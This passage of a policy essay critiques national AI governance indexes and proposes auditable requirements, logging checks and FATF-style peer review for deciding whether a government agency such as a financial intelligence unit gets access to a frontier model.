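Adams and colleagues found credible evidence that governments in 35 countries had used AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights, the rule of law or democracy. More than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance. The other categories include social scoring, discriminatory public services and the use of AI in armed conflict.

The index multiplies a country's score by 0.96 if there is evidence in one category, 0.93 for two, 0.91 for three and 0.90 for four or more. A score of 64 would fall to 61.4 with evidence in one category and to 57.6 with evidence in four. Researchers could record only one case per category, so scanning faces in one square lowers a country's score as much as scanning them in every city. Adams and colleagues admit that a country engaged in serious violations may still score fairly well.

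The penalty also depends on what outsiders can discover. Dividing a country's final score in the published table by the average of its five dimension scores gives the multiplier. It is 0.90 for both China and the Netherlands, 0.96 for Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021, and 1 for Turkmenistan, one of the world's most closed states. Without the penalty, the Netherlands would have come first instead of fifth.

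Researchers have documented more kinds of AI misuse by the Dutch government than by Myanmar's, probably because the Netherlands has a free press, independent courts and a public register of government algorithms, all of which make misuse easier to find. Adams and colleagues recognise this *detection bias*, but point out that they found evidence of misuse in a wide variety of countries. Researchers can therefore find misuse in many kinds of state, but it may still be easier to find in some than in others. A country may have no penalty because its government doesn't misuse AI or because it keeps the misuse secret.

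The index also leaves out Russia and Iran. Adams and colleagues chose countries partly based on where they could recruit suitable researchers. This is a sensible way to collect good data, but it probably excludes some of the governments people most want to know about.

### The World Internet Conference's assessment

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, covers only 24 countries but deals specifically with frontier AI. It uses public information up to 31 August 2026 and rates each country on 22 indicators, such as incident reporting and the ability to test models.

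The World Internet Conference (2026) has its headquarters in Beijing, and its founders include Alibaba and Tencent. One of the project's two leaders works at the University of Cambridge, and several European researchers contributed. But everyone in the writing group came from Chinese institutions or the conference itself, and China is one of the countries assessed. These ties are a reason for outsiders to check the ratings, which the published criteria allow them to do, but they aren't evidence that any particular rating is wrong.

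The method is better than the index's in one respect, which is that a country's tier on each indicator depends on which conditions it meets rather than on a sum of points. The tiers run from S, the highest, to D. One indicator covers how a government supervises its own use of AI. To reach the top tier, the government needs a permanent body in charge, binding internal rules, dedicated funding, a published inspection since 2024 and evidence that it acted on the inspectors' recommendations, so it can't make up for ignoring its inspectors by spending more.

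The next tier is much easier to reach. It requires the permanent body and the rules, plus any one of four things, including a training programme for civil servants, so a government could reach it without ever having published an inspection. Even so, only seven of the 24 countries reached either tier, and only six did so for registering AI systems and auditing what they do.

The conference publishes no country totals and warns readers not to treat the results as a ranking, which is sensible because governments disclose different amounts of information. The conference acknowledges that military uses are important but leaves them out of the assessment, which is a more serious limitation. A country could reach the top tier for supervising its own use of AI without anyone having examined how its army uses it. The Global Index at least counts AI weapons among its categories of misuse and records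 whether a country's policies exempt defence or security.

### Readiness for what?

Other indexes measure *readiness*, which often means being well placed to benefit from AI. *AI Ready* (2026), a report by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes a project to measure countries' "ability to reap the benefits of AI integration". A secret police force could also have this ability, so readiness in this sense doesn't show that a government is accountable.

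Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) is based on a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Google sponsored the index, according to Castro's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026). More than 70% of respondents used AI, but only 18% thought their governments used it very effectively. The index puts Singapore, Saudi Arabia and India in its top group, the "Advanced Adopters".

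The Global Index gives the same three countries 45, 33 and 42 out of 100. On civil society's involvement, India scores 45, Singapore about 3 and Saudi Arabia less than 2. The two indexes don't contradict each other, because public servants answering a survey can report whether they have useful tools and good training but are poorly placed to judge whether a citizen can challenge the results.

Rankings differ even more when indexes define good governance differently. A governance index released in July ranked China second to the United States (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Report ranks nation second after US*, 2026). The Global Index ranks the United States 27th and China 42nd. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, has said that China ranks first among emerging economies in AI preparedness, citing an internal assessment (World Internet Conference,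 2025). A supplier could probably find an index that gives a high rank to whichever government it wants to sell to.

### Why an average is the wrong test

Suppose assessors score two governments from 0 to 100 on capacity and on accountability. The first gets 80 for capacity and 30 for accountability, and the second gets 50 and 60. Both average 55, so a rule requiring an average of at least 50 would admit both, while a rule requiring at least 50 on each score would admit only the second.

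The minimum is the better measure because a government that lacks accountability becomes more dangerous as its capacity grows, as with the police force that searched phones. Raising the first government's capacity to 90 would improve its average but make it a greater threat.

Real scores hide differences in the same way. Nigeria and New Zealand are next to each other in the Global Index, with 45.9 and 45.8. Nigeria scores 51 for policy and New Zealand 30, but New Zealand scores 84 for enabling conditions and Nigeria 42. On the government's own use of AI in public services, New Zealand scores 46 and Nigeria 24. Somebody deciding whether to supply a model to either government would learn almost nothing from the totals.

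Using the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores multiplied together, would help a little because it falls further below the ordinary average as the gap between the scores widens. It gives the first government 49 and the second almost 55, so a pass mark of 50 would separate them. But a government with 95 for capacity and 30 for accountability would still pass, with 53.

Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, which sets out a method for comparing the AI policies of seven countries and the European Union. They don't give a country a better policy score for having more computers or a larger economy, and they tie each score to the provision that supports it. This makes their judgments easy to check, but they assess only what policies provide on paper, not whether anyone enforces them.

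Minimum scores also have a weakness, because a government that scores 49 fails when the minimum is 50, although no index can measure accountability that precisely. It is better to ask for facts that an assessor can establish, such as whether an outside auditor has ever obtained an agency's logs. Such facts are much easier to establish for one agency than for a whole country.

### One agency, one tool, one use

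*Trust Imperative 5.0* (2026), by the consulting firm BCG, found that government organisations in ten countries were struggling to determine what evidence was sufficient, what was safe enough and who should decide.

GAO's June 2021 framework for examining individual AI systems answers part of this question. It covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. For each, GAO lists what an agency should do, questions an auditor should ask and ways to check the answers. Under monitoring, for example, an auditor checks whether the agency has decided how far the system's performance may drift and set conditions for any new use.

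In February 2024 GAO reported how well the Department of Homeland Security had followed 11 of these practices for a tool that looks for personal information in reports of cyber threats. The department had fully followed four and partly followed five. It had not followed the other two, which were to document where the tool's data came from and to check that the data was reliable. Counting partial compliance as half gives a score of 59%, but that understates how serious the two omissions were, because poor data can spoil everything the tool does.

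An agency that rents a frontier model would have trouble with the same two practices, because suppliers rarely disclose all their training data. GAO's framework also lacks a pass mark and a rule for who should stop a system that fails, and an access decision needs both.

A country's financial intelligence unit receives banks' reports of suspicious payments and decides which ones to pass to the police. Such a unit might want a frontier model to read the reports, link them to other records and summarise the most suspicious. It could also abuse the model in obvious ways. In July 2020, Serbia's unit asked banks for the records of dozens of journalists and non-governmental organisations.

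The unit should have to meet every one of the following requirements, with no credit on one for doing well on another.

| Requirement | Evidence that would satisfy it | Who could judge | Grounds for suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal authority** | A law that covers this use and rules out others | A court or data protection authority | Use for a purpose the law doesn't allow |
| **Trained staff** | Analysts catch most of the errors that testers plant | A public testing institute or a university | Too few trained analysts left to check the results |
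| **Security** | Outside testers fail to steal data, and the unit can shut the model down in a drill | A cybersecurity agency that doesn't use the unit's data | A serious leak, or an agent that exceeds its limits |
| **Complete logs** | The log matches an independent count of requests | An auditor | An unexplained gap, or a log that someone has switched off |
| **Independent body with access** | A legal right to see records, and a history of getting them | A legislative committee or foreign reviewers | A refusal, a long delay or the overseer's dismissal without good cause |
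| **Redress** | People wrongly flagged have had the result reversed | An ombudsman or tribunal | A ruling that the unit ignores |
| **Past correction** | A fault that the unit found, traced through other cases and fixed | An auditor | A serious fault still there after the deadline for fixing it |

*Legal authority* has to cover what the model does with the banks' reports, not just the unit's right to receive them. A general duty to fight crime isn't enough, so the assessor should ask for the provision that allows a model to read all the reports and link them to other files.

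Certificates are poor evidence of *trained staff*. Testers could plant 20 false summaries among 200 accurate ones, ideally at the end of a long shift, and count how many the analysts catch. If analysts approve nearly everything, their review offers little protection against errors.

To check whether logs are complete, an auditor needs a second record that the unit doesn't control. If the supplier charged for 10,000 requests last week and the log contains 9,400, the unit must account for the other 600. On a classified network, the supplier may not see any requests, but the auditor could compare the log with the count from a sealed meter on the machines running the model.

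The auditor also has to read some of the entries, but a random sample can miss rare abuses. If 300 searches chosen at random are all lawful, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all searches are unlawful. If the unit makes a million searches a year, almost 10,000 of them could still be unlawful, and a minister who wants damaging information about a rival needs only a few. So the auditor should also check every search for a legislator, judge or journalist, and every search with no case number.

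For an *independent body with access*, the body's record of getting information matters more than its legal right to it, as GAO's audit of DOGE showed. An assessor should therefore ask the overseer for its last ten requests and how long each reply took. An overseer that has never requested anything has not passed the test.

When the work is secret, a low number of complaints doesn't show whether *redress* works. To test it, an ombudsman with security clearance could choose 50 people whom the model flagged and investigators later cleared, and check whether the unit corrected their records and told every agency that had received the original records.

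The requirement for *past correction* deliberately reverses the incentive in the Global Index's penalty. A unit that has reported ten mistakes and repaired them is a better prospect than one that says it has never made any. A new unit with no record could start with a short trial on old cases in which testers have hidden a fault. Finding the fault and working out which cases it affected would be reasonable evidence until the unit has a real fault to correct.

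### What happens when an agency fails

If a unit must pass seven separate tests, it may fail even when it deserves to pass them all. For example, if each test has a 10% chance of failing a deserving unit by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the unit's chance of passing all seven is 0.9 to the power of 7, or about 48%.

An agency should therefore be able to see the evidence, reply to it and retake a test, and could keep using the model for harmless work in the meantime. A shortage of trained analysts, for example, might be a reason to pause new investigations but not the translation of foreign documents. But if logs are missing or the agency refuses to let the overseer in, its use of the model should be suspended immediately and it should make its case afterwards, because those failures hide all the others.

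An overseer outside the agency also needs a practical way to stop the model. If the supplier hosts it, the overseer can order the supplier to close the account. On a classified network, the software could require a new key from the overseer each month. A short grace period would prevent a late key from interrupting an urgent case, provided that the software recorded everything done during it.

A threat to suspend an agency's use of a model is not credible if the agency can no longer work without it. A unit that has let its analysts go will say that switching the model off would let terrorists move money freely, and it may be right. One way to keep the threat credible is to make the unit work without the model for a week each year. This would be expensive, but it would also show whether the remaining staff could still do the work themselves.

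The assessment has to be repeated, as the failed vetting of Pegasus customers showed. A new model, a new purpose or a change in the law should each prompt a reassessment of the requirements it affects. The same applies if somebody close to the government replaces the overseer, because even though the unit's computers would be just as secure, the evidence that anyone would report an abuse would be out of date.

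### Can other governments do the judging?

Many countries don't have an independent court, auditor and ombudsman to make these judgments. Foreign reviewers could fill some of the gap. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, has decades of experience with a similar system in which members review one another.

In an FATF review, experts from other countries study a state's laws and then visit for about two weeks to interview officials, banks and others. They rate how well the state's laws and institutions meet FATF's 40 recommendations and, separately, how well the system works in practice, judged against 11 outcomes. FATF's members then discuss the draft and agree on the final ratings.

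Keeping the two sets apart has been useful, because an average of them would have looked like steady progress. In 2022 FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to achieve results.

FATF can also penalize a country for a bad assessment by putting it on a public "grey list". The IMF researchers Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. No AI assessment has comparable force, though one might gain some if access to a valuable model depended on the result.

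High stakes also give governments a reason to game the review. A government can pass laws just before the visit, because reviewers give credit for laws in force by the time it ends. It can show them its best cases and rehearse its officials. It can lobby other members before they agree on the ratings, and a member that expects its own review next year has a reason to be lenient.

Some governments use a review as cover for controlling their critics. In December 2020, a year after a critical FATF evaluation, Turkey passed a law that it presented as a response. The law also let the interior minister suspend officers of non-governmental organisations if they were facing terrorism charges. FATF recommends measures aimed at organisations with a real risk of financing terrorism, not at critics of the government. An AI review could be misused in the same way if a government answered a demand for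 complete logs by recording everything its citizens asked a public chatbot.

Assessments are harder to game when they test conduct directly. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking them to set up companies that would hide the owner's identity. International rules require firms that set up companies to identify their customers, but nearly half of the replies included no request for proper proof of identity. Firms in tax havens were stricter than firms in rich countries such as the United States, whose governments had helped to write the rules.

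Reviewers could test a financial intelligence unit in much the same way. With a court's permission, they could create a fictional opposition politician in the unit's database and have an insider search for him without a case number. They would then check whether the system blocked the search, whether the log recorded it and whether anyone asked the insider to explain it. Officials would find this harder to rehearse for than an interview, because they wouldn't know the date of the test or the name involved.

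Choosing reviewers would still be awkward. Governments won't show intelligence systems to rivals, and allies may be receiving the intelligence and be reluctant to criticize how the agency obtained it. The oversight bodies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already meet to compare methods, but they don't inspect one another's agencies. They would be good candidates to try such inspections because they have clearance and don't use the intelligence.

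Other countries might need a new body. The World Internet Conference describes two bodies that could contribute. An international network of government testing institutes has some of the technical skill, having run joint tests of AI systems, but it examines models rather than police forces. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include safe and fair development of AI. Neither has a mandate to inspect its members' security agencies, and a government is unlikely to accept a foreign auditor if it refuses its own. A supplier could make the review a condition of access, but this would put little pressure on agencies that can manage with an open-weight model.
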